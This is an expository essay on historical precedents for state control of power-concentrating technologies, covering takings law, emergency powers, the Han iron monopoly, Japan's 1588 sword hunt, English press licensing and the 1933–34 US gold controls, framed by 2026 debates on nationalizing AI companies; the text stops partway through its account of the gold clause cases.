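# Historical precedents for state control of technologies that could concentrate power

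## What state control consists of, and the legal powers behind it

State control is any legal power by which a government decides who may own, make, use, sell or know about something. Governments have repeatedly used it on resources and technologies that would give their holders unusual power over everyone else, such as gold, uranium, strong ciphers and wartime railways. Controls range from requiring a licence before a company ships a computer abroad to forbidding private possession of a material.

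Most episodes involve one or more of seven instruments:

- State monopoly: only the state, or bodies acting for it, may own or make the thing.
- Compulsory surrender: private holders must hand their goods to the state at a price the state sets, as Americans had to do with gold in 1933.
- Secrecy: people who know something, sometimes including those who discovered it, may not publish it or pass it on.
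- Export licence: goods, software or knowledge may leave the country only with official permission.
- Temporary seizure: the state takes over property or a running business for a limited time, often without taking title.
- Forced licensing: a patent owner has to let others use the invention.
- Shareholding: the state becomes part-owner of a company.

A government can use several of the methods on this list to nationalize a company or industry, which means transferring it lastingly to state ownership, so nationalization is not listed separately. Writers on AI also use the term "soft nationalization" for cases where the state controls private companies through contracts, rules and orders without owning them.

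### Ownership, custody and control

Ownership of an asset is legal title to it, custody is physical possession of it, and control is the power to decide who uses it, for what and on what terms. A private owner usually has all three, but state measures routinely separate them.

A government can own property without having custody of it. Under a federal scheme to stabilize raisin prices, for example, the US government acquired title to part of the crop in certain years, but the raisins sometimes stayed on the premises of the private firms that packed them, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government can also take custody without ownership, as it did when it occupied a laundry company's plant for the duration of the Second World War and then left. *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for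 members of Congress, describes the laundry case.

Shareholdings divide ownership and control in another way. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, describes two that the Trump administration acquired in 2025. The 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel made the government an owner but did not give it control. In U.S. Steel the administration took a "golden share", a share with special rights attached, which gives the government control over a few decisions but not the rest of the business. The government reportedly has a permanent say if the company wants to move its legal home abroad, cut planned investment or relocate jobs.

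The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI companies. It argues that the word "nationalization" obscures the practical questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access to it and who makes the final decisions. Formal seizure is the far end of a scale that starts with reporting duties. This seems right, and it applies well beyond AI. A state doesn't need to own a technology to stop its export, and if it takes ownership but leaves the technology where it was, it still has to inspect the previous owner or trust them.

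### Three purposes

Governments take control for at least three different reasons, and people who cite the history often run them together.

State control can serve three purposes. The first is to keep power out of private hands, because a person or company with enough gold, or with a powerful technology, could rival the state or dominate everyone else. The second is to keep power from foreign rivals. In that case the domestic holder may be a trusted partner, and officials worry about leaks and sales abroad. The third is to raise money or manage a crisis. Officials need not fear the holder at all when they want the gold itself, need the trains to run, or have to stop a bank from collapsing.

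A government's choice of instrument is rarely enough to show its purpose. Congress set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal agency, to rescue a failing banking sector, and in the mid-1930s it owned stakes in about half the banks in the United States. The golden share in U.S. Steel was the government's condition for letting a Japanese firm buy the company. Both are shareholdings, but neither had much to do with curbing private power. According to Harrell, since the 1950s the government has typically taken stakes in private companies only as part of temporary bailouts, and has generally planned to sell them once the crisis passed. Anyone who cites those bailouts to support permanent public ownership is relying on measures that had a different aim.

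The purposes can also conflict. An export ban may keep a technology from a rival country but leave the domestic company that makes it as powerful as before, or more powerful because the government now depends on it. Secrecy keeps knowledge from foreigners by concentrating it among a few people at home. Officials, like companies, also tend to offer several justifications at once. The Cairo Review complains that the AI company Anthropic's public case merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should stay ahead of China. For each episode in the later sections, we therefore need to find out which purpose the measure actually served.

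### Regulating property and taking it

A government can let owners keep their property but regulate what they do with it, or it can take the property for itself. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", but the government usually doesn't have to compensate owners when it only regulates their property.

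In the 2002–2003 season, a U.S. government committee ordered raisin growers to turn over 47 percent of their crop free of charge, and in the next season 30 percent. The Horne family refused and turned away the government trucks sent to collect the raisins. Officials then fined the family about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled that the Hornes owed neither sum. It held that the demand was a taking, that the government's duty to pay covers movable goods as much as land, and that the government could not avoid paying by making the surrender a condition of selling the rest of the crop.

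The government replied that making growers hand over raisins should be treated no differently from restricting sales or production. The Hornes conceded that officials could have banned the sale of raisins without committing this kind of taking, and a limit on production might have cost growers just as much. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the economic effect might be the same but answered that the Constitution is concerned with means as well as ends. The distinction matters a great deal to a government choosing among instruments, because acquiring property costs it much more than forbidding its sale. In an earlier case, the Court had found no taking where a law stopped owners from selling certain artifacts, because they could still keep them, give them away or leave them to their heirs.

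A government can go only so far by regulation alone. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled on a Pennsylvania law that forbade coal mining where it might make houses sink. The law left the owners of the underground rights with almost nothing, and the Court held that a regulation counts as a taking if it goes "too far". Since a 1978 case, judges have decided whether a rule goes too far by weighing the economic loss, the expectations the owner reasonably formed when investing, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York City had refused to allow a 53-storey tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The station's owner, which could still earn a reasonable return from the existing building, lost. If a rule leaves land with no economic use, the government must normally pay, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Owners of movable goods get less protection, because the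 Court has told them to expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

The same problem is harder with knowledge, because a government can make a secret worthless just by publishing it. In a 1984 case about pesticides, the Court decided that the government could require manufacturers to disclose trade secrets in exchange for a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. It made an exception for data that companies had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute had guaranteed confidentiality. The AI company xAI has used the argument about trade secrets to challenge AB 2013, a law that requires disclosures from developers. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any actual trade secret. The company appealed.

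Just compensation normally means market value at the time of the taking, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts exclude any value that comes from speculative plans for the property or that the government itself created. They also exclude most indirect losses, though the laundry company won payment for the customers it lost while the government occupied its plant. Market value is fairly easy to work out for a field, but much harder for a business whose worth depends on what it may do next year, or for a good whose price the state controls.

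The Takings Clause mainly requires the government to pay for property it takes, and does much less to limit its power to take it. Judges defer heavily to legislatures on what counts as a "public use". In a formal condemnation, federal officials may take possession as soon as they file the declaration in court. An owner who gets no such proceeding can sue afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally does not order the government to stop. Still, law professors Epstein and Peñalver agree in their joint commentary, *The Fifth Amendment Takings Clause*, that the clause upholds the principle that government should not single out isolated owners. A rule for a whole industry is easier to reconcile with that principle than an order addressed to two or three firms.

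### Acting first and going to court later

Emergency powers are those a statute lets a government use once it has declared a war or emergency. Officials can act as soon as the president signs the declaration. Judges review a measure only if somebody sues, and by then it is already in force.

The tariffs of 2025 followed this pattern. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. On 1 February 2025 President Trump invoked it to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. He used it again on 2 April to announce tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners. Lower courts held that the act gave no such authority, but they paused their rulings during the appeals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) recounts. On 20 February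 2026 the Supreme Court held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. By then importers had spent about a year paying duties that the act did not authorize.

Courts can also act faster. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills a few hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin, arguing that a stoppage would endanger national defence. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck the order down on 2 June by six votes to three. Part of its reason for not waiting was that later compensation might not protect the owners if the seizure was unlawful. The Court noted that damage to a working business might be impossible to measure afterwards, and that it was doubtful whether owners could recover anything for a seizure that officials had no authority to make.

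Sometimes officials need only threaten to use a legal power, and no court ever rules on whether they could. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that the government could use the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, to obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that the legality depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. A company facing that uncertainty has to decide whether to give in before anyone knows who would win in court.

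### What a precedent can support

In policy debates, a precedent is usually an earlier occasion when a government did something similar, rather than, as in law, a court ruling that later courts follow. People cite these examples to argue that a measure was lawful, feasible, or effective, but evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The 2025 tariffs were feasible, since the government collected them, but they were unlawful. Truman's lawyers could cite earlier presidents' seizures of property, but these did not help because most had rested on statutes and Truman's did not. In the tariff case, the government's lawyers cited President Nixon's temporary tariffs of the early 1970s and a 1975 ruling in which an appeals court read the same phrase, in an older statute, as allowing some tariffs. The Supreme Court thought one limited ruling from a specialised lower court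 was not enough to rely on. Chief Justice Roberts, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, also found it "telling" that no president had used the 1977 act for tariffs in almost half a century.

A measure may also look lawful only because nobody has challenged it. Harrell points out that companies that agree to give the government shares are unlikely to sue over them, even if they agreed under duress. The Intel stake shows that a government can acquire shares this way, but whether a court would uphold such a deal remains unknown.

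A measure can also be feasible without being effective. The Chinese government could take over its leading AI companies more easily than the American government could, but the Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory might lose its best researchers, work more slowly and fall behind, in which case the state would not get what it wanted from the takeover. Effectiveness is also the hardest of the three claims to establish, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure and because the answer depends on the measure's purpose. If a government seizes the railways in wartime to keep the trains running, and they keep running, the seizure has worked, whether or not it reduced the railway owners' power.

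People are discussing these old cases again in 2026 because a few companies hold the strongest AI models and some writers now openly want the state to take those companies over. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if investors stop funding them. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants a takeover now, with no payment to the owners, which is hard to reconcile with the just-compensation rule that spared the Hornes their fine.

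## Early state control of iron, weapons and printing

Rulers have long taken control of technologies partly because they feared what subjects might do with them. Historians have studied three cases in some detail: the Han dynasty's monopoly on iron in China, the disarming of Japanese villagers in 1588, and the licensing of printing in England until 1695. Fear was never the only motive, and in Japan and England officials enforced the rules much less strictly than they were written.

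### The Han iron monopoly

In 117 BCE Emperor Wu approved a state monopoly on making and selling iron throughout the Han empire, alongside one on salt. A monopoly on alcoholic drinks followed in 98 BCE. The emperor needed money, above all for his campaigns against the Xiongnu and other nomadic peoples, and private ironmasters were making fortunes. But the state had little experience of taxing anything except farming, and ironmasters could easily understate their output. The state solved this problem by bringing the producers into the government, as the historian Wagner puts it in *Technology as seen through the case of ferrous metallurgy in Han China*.

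The monopoly was feasible because of how the Chinese made iron. By the third century BCE most of it seems to have come from blast furnaces. Workers filled these tall shafts from the top with ore, charcoal and limestone, bellows blew air in near the bottom, and molten iron ran out. One excavated Han furnace measured about three metres by four across and stood perhaps five metres high. Such a furnace runs day and night and needs a lot of capital and labour, so production concentrates in large works that officials can find. Roman Europe smelted iron in bloomeries, simpler furnaces that suit small workshops, and thousands of villages had one. Wagner thinks the Roman state could never have enforced an iron monopoly and would have gained little from one.

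By 2 CE the Han state had 48 Iron Offices, each running at least one ironworks. They took over managers and skilled workers from the old private works and used convicts, and possibly conscripted peasants, for the unskilled labour. The offices sold cast-iron tools and raw iron, while separate state workshops turned the raw iron into weapons. Officials usually built the works just outside city walls, where they could watch both the works and the convicts. This made little economic sense, because carters had to bring in charcoal and probably ore over long distances, and the furnaces competed with townspeople for fuel.

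The state banned all other iron production. Large private works were too conspicuous to escape the ban, and many of their owners became managers of the new state works. It is much less clear whether officials could also stop small village producers. Wagner suspects that they did, because archaeologists have found no sign of bloomeries in China after the early Han period, and bloomeries were cheap and suited to remote places, so they ought to have survived ordinary competition. This argument rests on missing evidence, and the discovery of a later bloomery could overturn it. The state may also have undercut illegal producers, since convict labour probably appeared in its accounts as free.

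### The debate of 81 BCE

Six years after Emperor Wu's death, the court summoned scholars from the provinces and asked what the people were suffering from. They answered that the court should abolish the monopolies on salt, iron and drink. More than sixty critics took part, according to the traditional preface to the record of the debate, reproduced in Chinese Notes' *Discourses on Salt and Iron*. Their main opponent was the censor-in-chief, Sang Hongyang, who had helped shape the policies. An official named Huan Kuan compiled the *Discourses* some years later, between 74 and 49 BCE. According to the preface, he regretted that the court had not fully adopted the critics' proposals. The book is therefore not a neutral transcript, although Huan Kuan gave the government's side plenty of room.

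The officials defended the monopoly because they feared that rich families would build private followings. Before the monopoly, they said, "one family might gather a multitude of over a thousand persons" to smelt iron and boil salt. These workers had left their villages and their ancestors' graves, lived in remote mountains and marshes, and depended entirely on the family that employed them. The censor-in-chief warned that if the court gave the industries back, such men would form factions and become ungovernable. This argument would apply even if iron were useless for weapons, because the danger was that a rich man could command a large workforce out of the government's sight. The state works removed that danger by using convicts, kept under official guard next to a city. The officials also claimed that state craftsmen had better materials and training, and that a single producer could equalize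 prices.

The critics replied that farmers were worse off and that the state was now competing with its own people for profit. They said state tools were brittle and crude, and buyers could no longer choose between good and bad ones. The responsible officials were often away from their posts, which made tools hard to buy. Prices were so high that some of the poorest farmers tilled with wooden implements and ate without salt. Under the old system, the critics said, families had made tools with their own labour, carried them out to the fields in the busy season, and sold them on credit or swapped them for grain.

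They also pointed out that the managers of the state ironworks had become enormously rich. The officials didn't deny it, and answered that wealth naturally goes with responsible office. The monopoly checked private power by ending the ironmasters' independence, but many of them kept their position in the industry and profited from the change.

The court mostly sided with the officials. It dropped the alcohol monopoly and eased some labour and military service, as Hayward (2022) recounts, but kept the monopolies on salt and iron. Sang lost a power struggle the next year and the regent had him executed for treason, but the monopolies continued. The government abolished them in 44 BCE and restored them three years later. Few details survive, but Wagner thinks ideology probably drove the abolition and practical problems the reversal, because a government can't suddenly return a major industry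 to private owners without upsetting the whole economy.

The usurper Wang Mang, who reigned from 9 to 23 CE, tried to enforce the monopolies with harsh measures, but private producers openly ignored them. After the Han dynasty returned to power in 25 CE, it seems to have let private ironmakers work alongside the state offices. The government revived the monopolies in 85 and gave them up in 88.

### The sword hunt of 1588

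Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan after more than a century of war between feudal lords. In 1588 he issued an edict forbidding farmers to keep swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms or any other weapons. He argued in the edict, which *What Was the Sword Hunt in Japan* (2020) quotes in translation, that unnecessary weapons could make the annual rent harder to collect and help people start uprisings. He promised to use metal from the collected weapons in building a Great Buddha for a temple in Kyoto.

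Earlier Japanese rulers had also held sword hunts, but none on this scale. In one county of Kaga province, with about 3,400 households, the authorities took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers, 160 spears and other items, according to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*. Counting short swords, that is roughly three swords for every four households.

The county was not typical, however, and the edict's first article is a poor guide to what officials did. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, draws on the Japanese historians Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei to show that the second article mentioned only swords and short swords. Local domains carried out the order unevenly. It mainly targeted the wearing of swords in public, which marked a man as a member of the warrior class, and some townspeople could still get a licence to wear them. Other orders expressly let villagers keep guns to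 shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Even in three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, where officials seem to have banned the firing of guns, people could own them.

### Guns in Japanese villages after the sword hunt

Many English speakers know a different account from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese stopped using firearms for over two centuries after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Advocates of gun control cite this as a success. The American gun-rights advocate David Kopel also accepts Perrin's account, but he attributes the result to dictatorship and concludes that democracies need not copy it.

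Domain records contradict the story. These are some of the counts that Enomoto reports for the Edo period (1603–1867), when the Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns:

| Place | Guns held by villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto domain (some major parts) | 1,630 in 1634; 2,173 in 1641 | |
| Matsumoto domain | More than 1,000 in 1687 | 200 held by the domain's warriors |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain | 436 in 1745; 586 in 1836 | 955 households in 1745 |
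| Mibu domain | 158 in 1863 | 80 that the lord had to store for war in 1633 |

Villagers also kept blades. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and penalized those who didn't. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, a lord confiscated 324 firearms and 1,450 swords and short swords from the surviving rebels in his area. His successor gave the weapons back in 1639.

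The Tokugawa system mainly controlled how people used guns. A villager's gun nominally belonged to the domain, which kept a register, but the village looked after it from day to day. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted. Villagers sealed guns no longer in use. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Enomoto describes an unwritten understanding between lords and villagers that neither would shoot at the other. Protesting peasants brought guns but fired them as signals.

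This evidence refutes the claim that Japan was nearly gun-free, but it doesn't show whether Japanese gunmakers fell behind during the long peace, as Perrin also claims. Mass disarmament came only in 1945, when the Allied occupation ordered it. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated about 780,000 rifles and hunting rifles and almost 900,000 Japanese swords.

### Licensing the English press

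In 1557 the English crown gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. The charter let the company seize illicit editions and stop unlicensed books. This arrangement gave the crown an enforcer that knew the trade and the company's members a near-monopoly on it. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, limited the number of master printers to twenty and required a licence for everything they printed.

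Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 but set up its own licensing system in 1643. The poet John Milton attacked this system in *Areopagitica*, arguing that readers could judge bad books for themselves and that the law could punish a harmful author after publication. After the monarchy returned in 1660, one of Charles II's ministers told the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the civil war. The Licensing Act of 1662 largely restored the system of 1637, as Deazley (2008) shows in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*.

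The act controlled equipment and people as well as texts. Printers could work only in London, York, Oxford and Cambridge, and the act capped the number of master printers, journeymen and apprentices. Imported books had to come through London unless the importer had a special licence. A blacksmith who made ironwork for a printing press without telling the Stationers' Company faced a £5 penalty. Every manuscript needed approval from a licenser: senior judges for law books, the secretaries of state for history and politics, and the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London for religion, medicine and philosophy.

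With a warrant from the king or a secretary of state, a king's messenger could search any house he suspected of containing unlicensed books, by day or night. The company's officers could issue warrants to search its members' houses. Peers of the realm insisted on an exception, so messengers needed a special warrant to enter their homes. Officials often used general warrants, which did not refer to a specific cause. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) mentions the bookseller Francis Smith, who claimed to have been a prisoner forty times in twenty-four years, eighteen of them under general warrants. Another bookseller, Richard Janeway, had the company's searchers arrested for trespass.

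Unlicensed printing was nevertheless normal. A modern scholar examined 458 of the 491 items known to survive from 1668 and found the required licence on only 52 of them. Licensers were unpaid and often didn't finish reading what they approved, and authors of topical pamphlets couldn't wait for them. Kazan concludes that the government never tried to license every book, but used a missing licence as grounds for acting against publications it disliked for other reasons.

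The Stationers were also unreliable enforcers, because the people who were supposed to hunt for seditious books also sold them. Roger L'Estrange, a fierce royalist, complained in 1663 that despite a flood of seditious printing since 1660, the authorities had fined no booksellers and prosecuted only one. That August the government made him Surveyor of the Press. A group of printers also asked the king for a company of their own, and hinted that without a monopoly they would have to make their living by printing treason.

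The limits on presses worked much better. Nobody set up a legal press outside the four permitted towns until the act expired, and Kazan finds no new presses built elsewhere in England before then. Presses were heavy, noisy and fixed in one place, which made them harder to hide than pamphlets that could change hands in a tavern.

### Why Parliament let the law expire

The licensing act was temporary and needed regular renewal. Parliament let it lapse in 1679, when the opposition Whigs wanted to campaign freely against the king's Catholic brother, James, as heir to the throne. There were 23 periodicals by March 1681. Charles II responded with proclamations, trials and propaganda, and by August 1684 only four were left, even without a licensing act. James became king the next year, and a friendly Parliament revived the law. He then used his control of the press to silence Protestant writers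 and spread Catholic books, which did lasting harm to the reputation of licensing.

In 1693, after the revolution that removed James, the Commons voted to renew the act again by only 99 votes to 80. In 1695 they left it out of a bill to continue expiring laws. The House of Lords put it back, and on 17 April the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing, which British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* prints in full. Most concern money and trade. The company had a monopoly on most of the classical authors, charged extravagant prices for faulty editions, and could leave an importer's books to rot at the custom house. A few concern censorship. The act banned "offensive" books without defining them, and the Commons remarked that under King James books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive.

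Historians disagree about what the list shows. The Victorian historian Macaulay complained that the Commons had ended censorship without saying whether a free press was good. Deazley broadly agrees that the case was commercial, and traces much of it to the philosopher John Locke, who disliked the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers" and advised Edward Clarke, the member who presented the reasons. Kazan objects that nearly all the arguments were decades old, so something else must explain why they finally succeeded. One possible explanation is Parliament's new hostility to monopolies granted by the king. Another is public borrowing, because the Bank of England, founded in 1694, needed investors who could read reliable news.

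The monopoly explanation is better supported, since the Commons directly questioned the king's right to grant book patents. None of the eighteen reasons mentions the bank or public credit, so that part of the argument depends mainly on timing. The Commons also had not decided to leave printing entirely unregulated. Clarke had already introduced a milder press bill without compulsory licensing, but it did not become law, and members failed to agree on any other press bill over the next decade and a half.

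The Licensing Act lapsed in 1695, and a printer was working in Bristol within the month. The number of presses in London rose from about 50 that year to 150 in 1705. The government still punished printers after publication. It had executed one, William Anderton, for treason after a trial in 1693, but after 1695 it relied mainly on the law of seditious libel, according to the Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005).

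### Purpose, enforcement and ending

Keeping power out of private hands, one of the three purposes of control, was a motive in all these cases, usually alongside others. The Han court also wanted revenue, which most historians treat as its main aim. Hideyoshi also wanted rents, order and a visible distinction between warriors and everyone else. The English crown came closest to fearing the technology itself, since it blamed printing for a civil war, but it also granted a commercial monopoly, unrelated to sedition, in return for help with control.

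All three governments enlisted the people they were controlling. Ironmasters ran the state ironworks, villages supervised their own guns, and Stationers searched for illegal books. This worked best in Japan, probably because villagers had their own reasons to keep guns away from dangerous neighbours. It worked worst in England, where a bookseller could profit from the pamphlets the Stationers were meant to suppress. Large objects were also easier to control, and officials had far more success with blast furnaces and printing presses than with daggers and pamphlets.

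The controls ended in different ways. The iron monopoly decayed as the Han court lost power to provincial families. Japan's rules on wearing swords lasted until 1876, when a new government replaced them with a ban that included former warriors and exempted only authorized users such as soldiers and police. England's printing law had an expiry date, so its opponents only had to block a renewal. The Han reformers of 44 BCE had a harder job because they had to dismantle an industry that the state was already running. They succeeded, but the monopoly was restored three years later.

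## Compulsory surrender: the American gold controls of 1933 and 1934

On 5 April 1933 President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered people and companies in the United States to hand in most of their gold in exchange for other money. Nine months later he devalued the dollar, which raised the official price of gold by 69 percent, and the government kept the gain. Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974.

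The gold controls had a monetary aim. Officials were worried about large numbers of ordinary depositors all wanting gold or cash at once. They did not think that owning a lot of gold, which is not a technology, would make anyone dangerously powerful. Of the three purposes of state control, the episode therefore belongs with managing a crisis and raising money.

### The gold standard and the bank runs

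Under the gold standard, a dollar was legally a fixed weight of gold. An act of 1900 set the weight at 25.8 grains of nine-tenths pure gold, or 23.22 grains of pure gold. A troy ounce has 480 grains, so an ounce of gold was worth 480 ÷ 23.22 dollars, or $20.67. People could exchange paper money for gold coin at that rate. They could also hold gold certificates, which were banknotes that entitled the bearer to gold coin kept in the Treasury.

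The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to keep gold worth at least 40 percent of the notes it issued. A bank run strained that reserve because some depositors wanted banknotes, which the Federal Reserve had to issue and back with more gold, while others wanted the gold itself. Anyone who expected a devaluation had an extra reason to ask for gold, because it would be worth more dollars afterwards.

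By the time Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, banks had closed in 38 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Emergency Bank Act 48 Stat. 1 (1933)*. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* reports that currency held by the public grew by $1.78 billion in the four weeks to 8 March. On 6 March Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, blaming withdrawals of gold and currency "for the purpose of hoarding" and speculation against the dollar abroad. That day the Treasury also stopped paying out gold except under licence.

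### A wartime law in peacetime

Roosevelt based the closure on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 to let the president control dealings between Americans and foreign countries during the First World War. Section 5(b) let the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" the export and hoarding of gold. But the country was at peace in 1933, and the act seemed to apply only in wartime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) explains.

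Congress met on 9 March and fixed the problem that day by passing the Emergency Banking Act, which extended section 5(b) to "any other period of national emergency declared by the President". The Act also retroactively approved everything that Roosevelt and the Treasury had done under the section since 4 March, so anyone who argued that the bank closure had been unlawful now had to contest Congress's approval as well.

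Section 3 of the same act, printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Laws of the Seventy-Third Congress* (1933), created a separate power over gold. The secretary of the Treasury could require anyone to deliver "any or all" of their gold whenever he judged it necessary to protect the currency. He had to pay an equivalent amount in other American money. Anyone who refused owed a penalty of twice the gold's value, which the secretary could sue to collect.

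The president's power under section 5(b) carried criminal penalties but did not mention delivering gold to anyone. The power that expressly covered delivery, in section 3, belonged to the secretary. Roosevelt issued the April order under section 5(b) and signed it himself, and a federal judge later held that the wrong official had signed it.

The banks began to reopen on 13 March. By the end of the month, the public had put back about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn. The worst of the panic was therefore over before Roosevelt ordered anyone to surrender gold.

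### What people had to hand over

*Executive Order 6102* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited hoarding, which it defined as withdrawing gold from "the recognized and customary channels of trade" and keeping it out of them. The order covered individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations in the continental United States. They had to deliver their gold coin, gold bullion and gold certificates to a Federal Reserve Bank, or to any bank in the Federal Reserve System, by 1 May 1933. Anyone who acquired gold after 28 April had three days to deliver it.

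Each person could keep up to $100 in gold coin and gold certificates, equal to five $20 coins or a little under five ounces of gold. The allowance did not cover bullion. Collectors could keep coins with a recognized special value, and jewellers, dentists and others could keep the gold they reasonably needed for their work. Miners and refiners could keep normal working stocks. The order also exempted gold held for foreign governments and central banks, and gold that the Treasury had licensed for other purposes, such as re-export.

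These exceptions fit the monetary aim better than they fit a fear of the metal itself. Roosevelt let refiners keep large stocks of gold but demanded the surrender of gold certificates, which were paper.

Holders who wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. Company directors and agents who knowingly took part faced the same penalties. The Treasury paid reasonable costs of transport and insurance, and could extend the deadline where it would cause extraordinary hardship.

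Under the order, holders would receive an equivalent amount of other currency. The order didn't state a price per ounce, but $20.67 followed from the dollar's legal weight in gold. The surrender therefore looked like an exchange of one kind of money for another. A person who handed in a $20 gold coin got a $20 note, and on 1 May 1933 the law still treated the two as equal.

### From surrender to devaluation

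Over the following months the government gave itself the power to break that equality. On 20 April Roosevelt tightened the rules on exporting gold and dealing in foreign currency, and the dollar began to fall on foreign markets. On 12 May, eleven days after the delivery deadline, Congress authorized him to cut the gold content of the dollar by up to half. He could do so to stabilize prices at home or to protect foreign trade against other countries' depreciated currencies.

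A devaluation would have been very expensive for anyone who owed a debt with a gold clause, a contract term that promised payment in gold or its value. American bonds had routinely included such clauses for decades. On 5 June Congress declared them "against public policy" in a joint resolution. Debtors could now pay any debt, old or new, dollar for dollar in any legal tender.

At the end of August, *Executive Order 6260* (Roosevelt, 1933) replaced the April orders with a system of registration and licences. Owners had 15 days to file sworn returns stating how much gold they had, where it was, and why their business could not use other money. The returns, which also counted as licence applications, gave the government its first way to compile a list of declared gold. After 30 days nobody could hold gold without a licence, apart from rare coins and the $100 allowance, which now included bullion.

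The next day he gave gold miners much better terms. *Executive Order 6261* (Roosevelt, 1933) had the Treasury sell newly mined gold for them at a price equal to the best in free markets abroad. In October the government started buying newly mined gold itself, and it raised its price in steps. By 17 January 1934 it was paying $34.45 an ounce, according to the lawyers of one gold owner who later sued. Everyone else received $20.67 an ounce for gold they had to deliver under new orders from the Treasury secretary, which set that same day as the final deadline.

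On 30 January 1934 Congress passed the Gold Reserve Act, which confirmed the earlier orders and transferred the Federal Reserve's gold to the Treasury. The act also barred Roosevelt from setting the dollar's gold content above 60 percent of its old weight, while the limit from May still barred him from going below 50 percent. On 31 January he set the dollar at 15 5/21 grains, about 59 percent of the old weight, which made the price of gold $35 an ounce.

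### Who gained from the higher price

Suppose a woman had 100 ounces of gold coin and surrendered all of it to her bank on 1 May 1933, including the $100 she could have kept.

| | On 1 May 1933 | On 31 January 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal weight of a dollar, nine-tenths pure | 25.8 grains | 15 5/21 grains |
| Pure gold in a dollar | 23.22 grains | 13.71 grains |
| Price of an ounce | $20.67 | $35.00 |
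| Value of 100 ounces | $2,067 | $3,500 |

A person who surrendered 100 ounces of gold in 1933 received $2,067. Nine months later the same gold was worth $3,500, so she had missed a gain of $1,433. The price of gold rose by 69 percent (35 ÷ 20.67 = 1.69), while the gold in a dollar fell by 41 percent (15.24 ÷ 25.8 = 0.59). These percentages describe the same change, because if each dollar contains 59 percent as much gold, an ounce makes 1 ÷ 0.59, or 1.69, times as many dollars.

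She had lost a great deal compared with somebody who had ignored the order, or with a foreigner who held gold in London. But her $2,067 still paid rent and bought food at home, where prices had risen far less than 69 percent. She could not have bought her gold back legally or at the old price.

The Treasury recorded a profit of about $2.8 billion. That is roughly the same 69 percent gain as on the 100 ounces, since a reference entry on vLex puts the Treasury's gold reserves at the time of the gold-clause litigation at about $4 billion. Only part of the profit came from gold that citizens had given up since April 1933. The Reserve Banks had already held much of the stock, and under the Gold Reserve Act the Treasury credited them for it in dollars at the old rate, so it took the gain on that gold too.

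The act put $2 billion of the profit into the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury could use to steady the dollar by buying and selling gold and foreign currencies. In August 1934 the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, said in a radio address that the $2.8 billion profit was "under lock and key" for the present. He expected it to reduce the national debt eventually.

### Why private gold clauses fell

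Creditors went to court over the voided gold clauses, and the Supreme Court heard their cases together in January 1935. The government feared it might lose, and Roosevelt drafted a radio address to explain why he could not accept a defeat. He did not need it, because on 18 February the Court ruled for the government in every case by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote the main opinions.

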